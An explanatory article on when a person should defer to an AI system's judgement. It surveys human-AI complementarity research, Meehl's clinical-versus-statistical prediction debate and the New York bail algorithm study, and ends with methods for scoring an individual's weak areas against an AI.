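# Selective deferral to AI: when a person should let a machine's judgement replace their own

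## What selective deferral is and why it is debated

In selective deferral, a person accepts an AI system's answer on a defined set of cases and uses their own judgement on the rest. It can arise wherever a person and a machine can answer the same question, as when a radiologist and a software program read the same scan. The argument for it relies on the fact that people and machines often make mistakes on different cases.

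*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people from a single pool of participants made several kinds of judgement, with an AI system that was 73% accurate on each. Working alone, the participants were right 55% of the time on hotel reviews, some of them fake, and 81% of the time on photographs of birds. A typical participant would have done well to accept the AI's answers on the reviews and rely on their own judgement on the birds. In the experiment, participants who worked with the AI saw its answer and then decided for themselves. They reached 90% on the birds, higher than either the participants or the AI alone, but only 69% on the reviews, where copying the AI's answers would have been more accurate.

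### The vocabulary

The result on the birds is an instance of complementarity, which means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}, where L is the error on a set of cases with known answers. This standard is demanding. On the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised participants' accuracy by fourteen percentage points, but the pair still did not meet it. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the standard is also limited. Two poor judges can meet it by being slightly more accurate together than the better one is alone, however much time and effort that takes. And L can't be calculated until the true answers are known, so a person can't use complementarity to decide whom to believe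 on a new case.

Any scheme that picks between a person's answer and an AI's needs mutual coverage, meaning that each must be right on some of the cases the other gets wrong. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025) had four radiologists and a commercial AI service check the same 229 CT scans for sixteen kinds of abnormality. Judged against a consensus of senior colleagues, the radiologists each missed between 470 and 562 findings and raised between 5 and 27 false alarms, while the AI missed 161 and raised 262. The AI must therefore have caught at least 309 findings that any given radiologist missed, and each radiologist must have avoided at least 235 of the AI's false alarms. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the service, which is a reason for caution about the AI's overall lead, but less so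 about such a large difference in the kind of error.

Individuals differ too, even within one profession. Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, tested two radiologists and two AI products on 353 lung nodules and masses. For Reader A, who had 19 years of experience, the odds of detecting a hazy "ground-glass" nodule were about a fifth of the odds for a solid one, and nodules near the centre of the lung were also harder to detect. Reader B, who had five years of experience, had no statistically significant weakness on any type of nodule. One of the AI products was also weak on central nodules, so it is doubtful that it would help Reader A with those. These odds compare each reader with their own performance on other nodules, so they do not show that either product would have found the ones Reader A missed.

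Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The participants who judged hotel reviews must have under-relied on the AI at least sometimes, since following it on every review would have given them 73% accuracy.

A system is calibrated if events to which it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and the same holds for its other probabilities. This matters because, before the outcome is known, an AI's stated confidence is often the best clue to where it will fail. But calibration is not enough, because a forecaster who gives every case the overall average probability is perfectly calibrated, yet those forecasts do not help anyone tell cases apart.

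Selective deferral can be confused with "learning to defer", the machine-learning term for the opposite arrangement, in which engineers train a model to pass some cases to a human. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, for a system that either answers on its own or hands the case over. Both approaches may assign the same cases to the person and the same cases to the machine, but their defaults differ. When nothing triggers the rule, the person decides under selective deferral, while the machine decides under learning to defer.

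### Meehl and the broken leg

The dispute over when experts should defer to a mechanical judgement is older than the field of AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared predictions that clinicians made in their heads with predictions from a formula or a table of past cases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, estimated that about 20 such comparisons existed in 1954. After correcting one that Meehl had scored in the clinicians' favour, they found that the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every case. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades with extra information from an interview, personality and interest tests and an eight-page questionnaire. An equation using only aptitude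 score and high-school record roughly matched the counsellors' accuracy for women and beat it for men.

Later reviews also found that a formula usually matches or beats a clinician. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies. The formula did better by a margin of practical interest in 64, the two were about level in 64, and the clinician did better in 8. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of that analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better on 52% of them, the two were comparable on 38%, and clinical judgement did better on 10%.

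Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the result follows almost by definition from how the comparison is set up. The argument assumes that the clinician and the formula receive the same record for each patient, that the outcome is yes or no, and that only average performance counts. Patients with identical records then form a group, and the only fact about the group that affects the score is the share q for whom the outcome was yes. If the penalty is the squared error, the average penalty for a prediction p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The best available prediction is therefore the group's own rate, and past rates are a good estimate of it as long as the future resembles the past. A clinician who makes different predictions for identical records can expect a worse score.

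The argument no longer holds when the person knows something that is not in the record. Meehl's own example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays according to the table but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who has seen the leg should disregard the table. The broken leg is private information, meaning a fact available to the person but not to the algorithm. Such information is the classic reason to expect a person to beat a generally superior machine on some cases.

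Meehl granted that clinicians might notice such things, but he wanted their claims tested. He proposed recording each time a clinician declares a case to be different and counting how often the clinician turns out to be right. If the clinician is right less often than the table, the table's judgement should stand. His book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word". Jon Kleinberg and colleagues did a similar analysis of judges' bail decisions in 2018.

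The eight studies in which clinicians did better than the formula are awkward for selective deferral. Grove and Meehl had hoped these studies would reveal areas where people do better, but found no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. They attributed the results to chance and to the additional data that clinicians had in most of the studies. This is a good argument against returning whole fields to human judgement, but a weaker one about individual cases, because a formula can do better across a study and still do worse on a recognisable group of cases within it. A tally of whole studies would hide that. Grove and Meehl also excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement on hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. This was reasonable, since the clinicians would have had an easier task, but those comparisons are the closest the older literature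 comes to dividing cases between people and formulas.

They were equally unimpressed by practitioners who said they "use both" methods, because anyone making a prediction about a particular patient must combine the facts by one method or the other. Selective deferral meets this objection only if people decide in advance which method governs which cases, and then track how accurate the predictions are.

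### What happened when people saw the machine's answer

Meehl's studies compared experts with formulas. In most recent experiments, the person sees the AI's output and then makes the decision. The most cited evidence on this arrangement is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64). On average, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but the size and even the direction of this difference depended on the circumstances.

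| Experiments | Person with AI against the better party alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance, although the gap between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. The split by relative strength matters more to anyone thinking of deferring. Vaccaro and colleagues conjecture that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling when to trust the machine. If so, the people who would gain most from an AI's answers are the least able to judge when to take them, and letting them choose case by case is a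 poor way to get the benefit. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the systems behind these figures, the person heard the AI's view and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87) is compatible with either benefit or harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* thus leaves selective deferral largely untested. Another objection is that practice might change how well people use advice, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments that include learning and test how it happens.

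Newer AI has not changed the broad result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. As of 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 effect sizes allow the second comparison, and excluding outlying experiments changes that estimate to −0.20. In both meta-analyses, the gains over people alone tended to be larger in smaller experiments, so the estimated benefit may be somewhat inflated.

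Results were better where people and AI divided the labour, for example by taking different sub-tasks. But the analysis is exploratory, and splitting a task into parts is different from dividing cases between a person and an AI. There is firmer evidence that people and AI make different errors, which makes a gain possible. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems outperformed either kind alone, because their systematically different errors cancelled out. However, these groups pooled their judgements without anyone deferring, so a lone practitioner with one AI system needs another way to benefit from those differences.

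### Three policies

Whoever organises the work can let the person always decide, let the machine always decide, or divide the cases between them. Letting the person decide, with or without advice, is the usual arrangement, and law or ethics sometimes requires it. There is also a case for it when rare mistakes are very harmful and people are good at catching them, even if the machine is more accurate on average. On the evidence above, letting the machine decide looks better when the AI is clearly stronger and only accuracy matters. But Recht points out that practitioners lose expertise and grow complacent, and that a doctor or a judge may weigh benefits to the individual that no score measures.

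Jain and colleagues report results for all three policies on one task, checking 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6% of the sentences, and the AI was right on 87.7%. When the researchers gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%. On the other 1,638 sentences, accuracy calculated from these figures was about 92% for the AI and 82% for people.

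The gain over using the machine alone is the person's advantage on the cases they keep, multiplied by the share of cases they keep. Here, an advantage of 10.8 points on 15% of the sentences gives a gain of about 1.6 points overall. Dividing the cases can therefore help even when the machine is much better on average, but the gain is small if the person keeps few cases. The example also makes the division look a little better than it should, because the "person" was a panel and the researchers chose the cut-off from among those that worked best on the same sentences.

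To divide cases in this way, an organiser has to do the following:

1. Collect the person's past judgements along with the true outcomes, and look for kinds of case on which the same errors recur. This is harder than it sounds where outcomes appear only after one decision: nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.
2. Score the AI on the same cases. A person's weak spot is a reason to defer only if the AI is stronger there.
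3. Write a rule that sends each new case to one party or the other, using only what is visible before the outcome, such as the type of case or the AI's confidence.
4. Choose what the person sees of the AI's work, and when. An answer, a confidence score and a bare list of evidence can affect the same person differently.
5. Settle who has the last word, including whether the person may override the AI on its own cases, and record each override so that somebody can check it as Meehl proposed.
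6. Measure again at intervals. Jain and colleagues found that forms of AI assistance which had helped their raters stopped helping as the raters gained practice, and Recht warns that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes.

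## Testing whether experts are predictably wrong: the bail study

The comparisons that followed Meehl's book scored clinicians and formulas on cases with known outcomes. In much professional work, though, the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone sees. After an arrest in the United States, for example, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court sees whether a released defendant comes back for the court date, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have.

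Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way to compare judges with an algorithm despite this gap. They estimate that releasing New York defendants in order of predicted risk would cut crime by up to 24.7% with no extra jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no extra crime. "Crime" here means failure to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. Their 2017 working paper of the same title explains the method at length and gives the figures as 24.8% and 42.0% in its abstract.

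### Prediction and payoff

The researchers chose bail deliberately because it is a prediction problem. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) had used a toy example to separate decisions that depend on cause and effect from those that depend only on a prediction. A policymaker considering paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dances cause rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, since the umbrella does not affect the weather. Bail is like the umbrella decision because jail is already known to prevent a missed court date, and the judge has to predict whether the defendant would miss it if released.

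The decision to jail a defendant depends on the judge's payoffs, meaning how much the judge cares about each result, as well as on a prediction. Suppose the judge counts jailing a defendant as a harm of *a* and a missed court date as a harm of *b*, and the defendant would miss court with probability *p*. Release then has an expected harm of *pb*, so a judge who wants the lower expected harm should jail the defendant when *p* > *a*/*b*. The prediction is *p*, and the payoffs determine *a*/*b*. When a judge releases someone with a 50% risk of missing court, an observer can't tell from that one decision whether the judge underestimated *p* or thinks jail is very harmful.

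The researchers avoided sentencing, which looks similar to bail, because of the same distinction. An algorithm can predict reoffending, but a sentence also reflects deterrence, retribution and remorse, which no dataset measures. So even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, that would not show that the judge's sentences were wrong.

### The data and the algorithm

The records cover 1,460,462 cases from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges made a release decision in 758,027 of them. For the working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 203,338 of these for a final test before publication and used the other 554,689. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants in those remaining cases, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

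The algorithm used the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and the defendant's age. It had no information on race or ethnicity. The judges had the same information as the algorithm and could also see the defendant. They also had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. The algorithm was therefore compared with judges who already had a simple statistical aid, though apparently a weak one that they gave modest weight.

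The researchers used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, and assigns the same risk to every case in a group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the results. They trained the trees on 80% of the working cases and kept the other 20%, or 110,938 cases, for testing. To choose how complex the trees should be, they split the training cases into five parts, fitted the trees on four and checked them on the fifth.

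The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who attended, the algorithm rated the first as riskier about 71% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that such a score is a poor guide to whether an algorithm would improve decisions, because that also depends on how well judges already decide. A poor algorithm would help if judges decided by tossing a coin, and even a very accurate one could add nothing if they already ranked defendants perfectly.

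Ordinary logistic regression also beat the judges, though the trees' gain was 25% larger. The two methods differed most at the top of the risk scale, where they agreed on only 30.6% of the riskiest 1% of released defendants. Defendants whom only the trees put in that group missed court 54.4% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those whom only the regression put there.

### The riskiest one per cent

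Judges released over 90% of defendants at the low end of predicted risk, where most defendants are. They broadly agreed with the algorithm, since their release rate fell as predicted risk rose, but the rate levelled off far above zero. Among the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

Two explanations would mean that the judges had not made a mistake. They might have noticed something in the courtroom that led them to jail the riskier half of this group. Or they might have thought jail so harmful that even a 56% risk did not justify it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that predicted and actual rates matched closely among released defendants across the whole range of risk. This shows that the high-risk people whom judges released really were high-risk. It doesn't show whether the jailed ones were riskier, because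 the algorithm had learned from released defendants and should fit them well either way.

Machine-learning researchers call recorded outcomes labels, and the selective labels problem is that labels exist only for cases the human decided in one particular way. If a new bail policy would jail someone whom the judge released, the record shows whether that person missed court, and so whether jail would have prevented it, but there is no such record for someone whom the judge jailed and the policy would release. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the older comparisons of experts with formulas largely ignored this problem, for example by looking only at applicants whom an employer had hired.

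### Using strict judges to test the ranking

Kleinberg and colleagues got round the problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency. Among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, the average mix of defendants did not depend on how lenient the judge was. They checked this by reshuffling the judges' leniency labels 1,000 times within each group and comparing the real pattern with the shuffled ones. They kept the 577 groups that had at least five judges and divided the judges in each into fifths by release rate. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, the next fifth 76.3% and the strictest 60.6%.

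The most lenient fifth of judges would release 829 of 1,000 defendants, and the next fifth would release 763 of 1,000 similar defendants, so the stricter judges in effect jail 66 more people. The researchers could choose their own 66 to jail by removing the people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judges' 829. All 829 were released, so their outcomes are on record. The method is called contraction because it only shrinks a group that judges actually released.

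| Judges compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates if chosen at random | Fall under the judges' own choices | Fall if chosen by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 8% | 9.9% | 20.1% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 12% | 13.7% | 26.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 16% | 20.6% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 27% | 30.7% | 49.8% |

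In the random column, jailing 6.6 out of every 82.9 released people without regard to risk prevents about 8% of the missed dates. The judges did a little better, and the algorithm did much better than the judges. All 66 of the extra people jailed in the example could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third of the people the judges chose came from that group, and the rest came from across the range of risk.

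Reluctance to jail people does not easily explain this pattern. It may lead a judge to release some risky defendants, but it does not explain why a stricter judge releases high-risk defendants and jails low-risk ones. Private information is not a good explanation either. If the stricter judges had seen signs of risk in defendants who looked safe on paper, their choices should have prevented more missed court dates than a ranking based on the file, but they prevented only between half and three-fifths as many.

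Another objection is that part of the algorithm's success might be due to the lenient judges. The contraction method starts from the defendants they released, and they may have been unusually good at spotting risks that the file does not show. If so, those defendants would be safer than defendants with the same file whom stricter judges released, and an algorithm trained only on the lenient judges' releases would predict too few missed court dates among the stricter judges' releases. Kleinberg and colleagues ran this test and found that the algorithm's predictions were about right.

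### Re-ranking everyone

Contraction can only evaluate policies that jail more people. To estimate the effect of releasing all defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, the researchers needed outcomes for people whom judges had jailed. They assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. Under this assumption, they estimated that the policy would cut missed court dates by about 25% at the same release rate, or cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to about 15% with no more missed dates. The algorithm also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases.

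The assumption could easily be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but that isn't in the algorithm's data. If judges jail every young defendant who has one, they will release only young defendants without one, and the algorithm will underestimate the danger of releasing those who were jailed.

The working paper therefore includes a worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. Even then, re-ranking would cut missed court dates by 14.4% or jailing by 18.5%. The benefit remains because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released and whose outcomes are known. The estimated reduction in jailing depends more on the assumption and falls by more than half.

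Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban US counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these places asked judges to consider public safety as well as flight, so the outcome was either a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges released 52.5% of the riskiest 1%, not far below their overall rate of 61.6%, and 76.6% of those released from this group missed court or were rearrested before trial. Re-ranking would have cut this combined outcome by 18.8% at the same release rate, or cut jailing by 24.5% without increasing the combined outcome. The national data do not identify judges, so the researchers could not repeat the contraction test, which compares strict judges with lenient ones. The replication therefore extends only the weaker half of the New York evidence to other places.

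### What else the judges might have wanted

An algorithm can beat judges on missed court dates but do worse on something else the judges care about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They looked first at other kinds of crime, since judges may worry about violence regardless of what the law tells them to consider. Ranking defendants by flight risk alone would also have reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for violent crime by 15.0%, at the same release rate.

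The results on racial equity are less clear. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those the judges jailed and would have made up 90.1% under the algorithm, with a higher share of Black defendants and a slightly lower share of Hispanic ones. If the algorithm had to release white, Black and Hispanic defendants at equal rates, missed court dates would still have fallen by 23.0%.

Matching the judges' own racial balance barely reduced the algorithm's gains, but that balance is a doubtful standard. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to the disparate impact of the release decisions. They also relied on the near-random assignment of judges, but used it to estimate the average risk in each group.

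The result was much the same when the algorithm had to match the judges' release rate in each borough and each quarter of the year, so practical limits such as a full jail, which might force a judge to release risky people, explain little of it. Among defendants whom judges released without any bail, the riskiest 1% missed court 59.2% of the time, so judges were not simply setting bail too low for people they meant to keep in jail.

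The records do not contain employment or family circumstances, and a judge might want to spare a parent or someone with a job. For indirect evidence, Kleinberg and colleagues used a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines that drew on statistical predictions. Those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines, which they would have had no reason to do if their decisions were already achieving what they wanted. This inference is loose, since judges may also follow guidelines because their court issued them.

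### A warning before a risky release

Under full re-ranking, the algorithm would make the recommendation in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a more modest policy, in which judges work as usual and get a warning only when they are about to release a defendant whose predicted risk is above a set level. They compare this policy to a "driver assist" system that alerts a driver who is drifting out of lane, and full re-ranking to an "auto pilot" that the judge could still override.

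The warning is close to a practical form of selective deferral. The judge defers to the algorithm only when about to release a high-risk defendant, and decides all other cases without its input.

If judges followed every warning, jailing one more defendant in every hundred would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%. Of every 100 defendants who come before a judge, about 74 go free and about 11 miss court. Jailing one more person from the riskiest group, with a 56% chance of missing court, prevents 0.56 missed dates on average, or about 5% of the 11. Jailing one more released person at random would prevent only about 1.4% of missed dates.

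The benefit of each extra detention shrinks as the warning level falls. To find plausible levels, the researchers looked at the predicted risk of the extra people each stricter group of judges jailed, and deliberately took a low value from each group's range. With warnings above a predicted risk of 39.7%, detention would rise by 2.9 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 11.8%. With warnings above 30.7%, detention would rise by 6.7 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 23.4%.

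These figures also imply that, at the higher warning level, slightly more than half of the extra people jailed would have come to court if released. At the lower level, about 60% would have. Whether that is acceptable depends on the payoffs, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave that decision to society.

The warning policy is much easier to evaluate than re-ranking because it affects only people whom judges released. The researchers could therefore count the missed court dates directly, without guessing how people in jail would have behaved, and hidden facts such as the gang tattoo can't bias the count.

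The same feature means the warning can only add to the jail population, whereas re-ranking achieves a similar fall in missed court dates with no extra jailing. A second warning, for judges about to jail a low-risk defendant, could offset the increase. But estimating its effect would require knowing whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released, which the data don't show.

The one large assumption left is that judges would follow the warnings, and old records can't test it. If judges ignored half of the warnings at random, the benefit and the extra jailing would both halve. The results per detention would be better than in the simulation if judges ignored mainly mistaken warnings, and worse if they ignored mainly correct ones. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government summary of the research, stresses that even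 a perfect model would achieve nothing if judges were unwilling to use it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, which is some reason to doubt that judges would ignore mainly the mistaken warnings. Kleinberg and colleagues present their figures as a base case and say that only experimental pilots can measure the real effect.

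### The predicted judge

To learn why the judges went wrong, the researchers trained a second algorithm on the same case files to predict the judges' decisions. Its training data did not include which defendants later missed court. They call this algorithm the predicted judge. Given a file, it estimates the probability that a judge would jail the defendant.

The study then repeated the contraction exercise, removing people from the lenient judges' released group in order of how likely judges were to jail them. With 6.6 percentage points of extra detention, this predicted judge cut missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the real judges and 20.1% for the algorithm trained on defendants' behaviour. For the strictest fifth of judges, the reductions were 39.9% for the predicted judge, 30.7% for the real judges and 49.8% for the algorithm.

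A model that copies the judges' habits can beat the judges only if their departures from those habits do harm on average. Those departures reflect things that are not in the file, such as the defendant's manner, eye contact or clothes, or the judge's mood that day. In a later co-written paper, Mullainathan describes the same judge treating similar cases differently from day to day, which behavioural scientists call noise. Meehl's broken leg is a case where private information helps. In the New York courts, such information seems to have hurt more often than it helped, though judges may still have noticed something relevant in some cases.

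The predicted judge might do better than real judges because it averages over many people, and an average of many opinions is often better than any one of them. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models of individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each. These models also did better than the judges' actual decisions. It is harder to rule out that judges depart from habit for reasons the records do not measure, such as sympathy for a defendant's family. Their decisions would then look noisy as predictions but still serve a purpose.

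The three sets of figures can also be used to separate two kinds of mistake. The algorithm's advantage over the second fifth of judges was 10.2 points. Inconsistency accounts for 3.5 of these, measured as the gap between the real judges and the predicted judge. The other 6.7 points come from habits that are wrong even when applied consistently, such as giving too little weight to a defendant's prior record. A person could reduce inconsistency by following their own usual rules more faithfully, but wrong habits need correction from outside, because the person will repeat the same error each time.

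The predicted judge also helped to locate the difficult cases. Research on schools has found that head teachers can pick out their best and worst teachers but struggle to tell those in the middle apart. Judges, by contrast, treated low-risk defendants consistently, but among defendants with equally high risk, the predicted chance of jail ranged from low to high. The judges had trouble mainly with high-risk defendants, which is why a warning limited to those defendants could achieve so much.

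### A test that allows for unknown motives

The bail study dealt with other motives and private information one at a time. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a statistical test that allows for both at once. Rambachan wrote in a 2022 draft that researchers do not know what decision makers want or what information they have. The test therefore looks for decisions that no reasonable combination of motives and information could explain.

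Suppose a judge jails every defendant whose risk of missing court, as the judge sees it, is above some threshold. If the judge's predictions are sound, the people released from any group should miss court at an average rate no higher than the threshold, and the people jailed from any group would have missed it at a rate no lower. Now suppose, using invented numbers, that defendants with long records miss court 50% of the time when this judge releases them, while the defendants with short records whom the judge jails would have missed it at most 30% of the time. The threshold would have to be both at least 50% and at most 30%, which is impossible. The judge must therefore be misjudging risk, whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom.

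The 30% ceiling is calculated from the results of more lenient judges. Suppose the judge jails 40 out of 100 defendants with short records, and 4 of the 60 released miss court. Lenient judges release 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 6 of those miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed it too, at most 16 of the 100 would miss court if everyone were released. That total includes the 4 whom the judge released, so at most 12 of the 40 in jail would have missed court, which is 30%.

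The argument needs one substantial assumption, which is that the judge cares about the length of a defendant's record only as a sign of risk. If the judge has another reason to apply a different threshold to people with long records, there is no contradiction. Whoever runs the test therefore has to state which characteristics may affect the payoff.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes about the risk of misconduct. This is a minimum because the test counts only judges whose decisions cannot be explained in any way it permits, so the other judges may also predict poorly. The estimate is consistent with the finding that the algorithm did better than all 25 of the busiest judges, since a judge can do worse than an algorithm and still make decisions that can be explained. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial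 Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies the test to the city's records. Ludwig also co-wrote the bail study.

Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's conclusion that replacing judges entirely with an algorithm would have ambiguous effects. It would remove the judges' mistakes, but also whatever useful private information they have. This is an argument for replacing judges' decisions only in the kinds of case where the test finds mistakes.

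### Repeating the test in another field

Researchers who want to try this elsewhere should first check that the decision depends on a prediction, and then list everything else the decision-makers might be trying to achieve. For example, Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, studied antibiotic prescribing with a model in which doctors can differ both in how well they predict and in what they value. A doctor who prescribes more than a colleague may be worse at recognising bacterial infections, but may instead worry more about leaving one untreated, which is not a prediction mistake.

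The next step is to check which outcomes are missing. A bank can learn from its loan records what would happen if it refused more applicants, but not if it accepted more. If a hospital learns the truth only about patients it tests, it can study the effect of testing fewer people. In each case, the policy that is easy to evaluate shrinks the group with known outcomes, and it may not be the policy anyone wants.

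Contraction also needs several decision makers who receive similar cases and differ in how often they say yes. The comparison fails if, for example, a hospital sends its hardest cases to its most experienced doctors. Researchers should test for such sorting before they look at results. Contraction can't be used for a lone practitioner, who has no stricter or more lenient colleague for comparison.

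The algorithm must use only facts on record at the time of the decision, and the researchers should test it on cases not used to build it, preferably including some from a later period. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a version on cases from 2008 to 2012 and found that its advantage was at least as large on cases from early 2013.

Sample size also matters, especially for a warning that applies only to extreme cases. Even with 110,938 test cases, the riskiest 1% of released defendants contained only 818 people, and the standard error on their rate of missed court dates was 1.7 percentage points. With 1,000 test cases and a similar release rate, that group would contain seven or eight people.

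## Judging where one person is weak

The bail study had hundreds of thousands of cases and many judges to compare. Someone deciding when to defer to an AI usually has only their own record, perhaps a few dozen cases of each kind. With so few cases, an apparent weakness may be real or may be due to chance.

### Scoring the person and the AI on the same cases

An area is a kind of case that the person can recognise before the outcome is known, such as hazy lung nodules for a radiologist or termination clauses for a lawyer. The person should write down the areas before looking at any results. Someone who has already seen the mistakes can define an area to fit a cluster of them, and that area will look weak even if the cluster arose by chance.

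The person and the AI then need scores on the same past cases. If they judged different cases, a gap between their scores may only mean that one had easier cases. The person must have answered before seeing the AI's output, and the cases must be new to the AI, as in the bail study.

Suppose that both have judged 50 cases in one area, with these invented results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
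| Person right | 25 | 5 |
| Person wrong | 11 | 9 |

The person scores 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the AI scores 36, or 72%. They are both right or both wrong on 34 of the cases, so deferring on those would not change the score. On the other 16, deferring would correct 11 errors and introduce 5, a net gain of six cases, or 12 percentage points.

A sign test measures how easily luck could produce such a gap. If the person and the AI were equally good in this area, each would be equally likely to be right on a split case. The chance that 16 coin tosses divide at least as unevenly as 11 to 5, in either direction, is about 0.21. Researchers conventionally want a figure below 0.05, which would take a split of at least 13 to 3. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the split would be 22 to 10 and the chance about 0.05.

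A result of 0.21 does not mean that the two are equally good. A rough 95% interval for the AI's advantage runs from −3 to +27 points, so the AI could be much better or slightly worse. If every possible success rate for the AI on split cases had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it is the better judge here would now be about 93%. A person who had to choose today, and for whom all errors were equally bad, should probably defer, but they should treat the choice as provisional and keep scoring both sides.

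One kind of error is often worse than another. If the 5 cases that only the person got right were cancers, and the 11 that only the AI got right were healthy patients whom the person would have recalled for a second scan, the person's judgement might be safer despite its lower score.

### Allowing for luck

Any score on 50 cases reflects both ability and luck. An unusually low score probably includes some bad luck, and the person is unlikely to be as unlucky next time, so their next score will tend to be closer to their usual level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

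Shrinkage corrects for it by moving the score in one area towards the person's general accuracy. Suppose that the person is right on 75% of cases overall, and that this general figure counts for as much as 40 cases in the area. The estimate is then

(50 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.75) / (50 + 40) ≈ 0.67.

The person's estimated accuracy in the area rises from 60% to about 67%. If the AI's 72% comes from a much longer record and needs little correction, its advantage falls from 12 points to about 5. Otherwise the AI's score needs correcting too.

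The weight of 40 is a judgement about how much the person's ability varies between areas. In the usual statistical model, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points in true accuracy. A smaller weight suits someone with very uneven training. The choice matters less as the record grows. With 400 cases at 60%, the same calculation gives about 61%.

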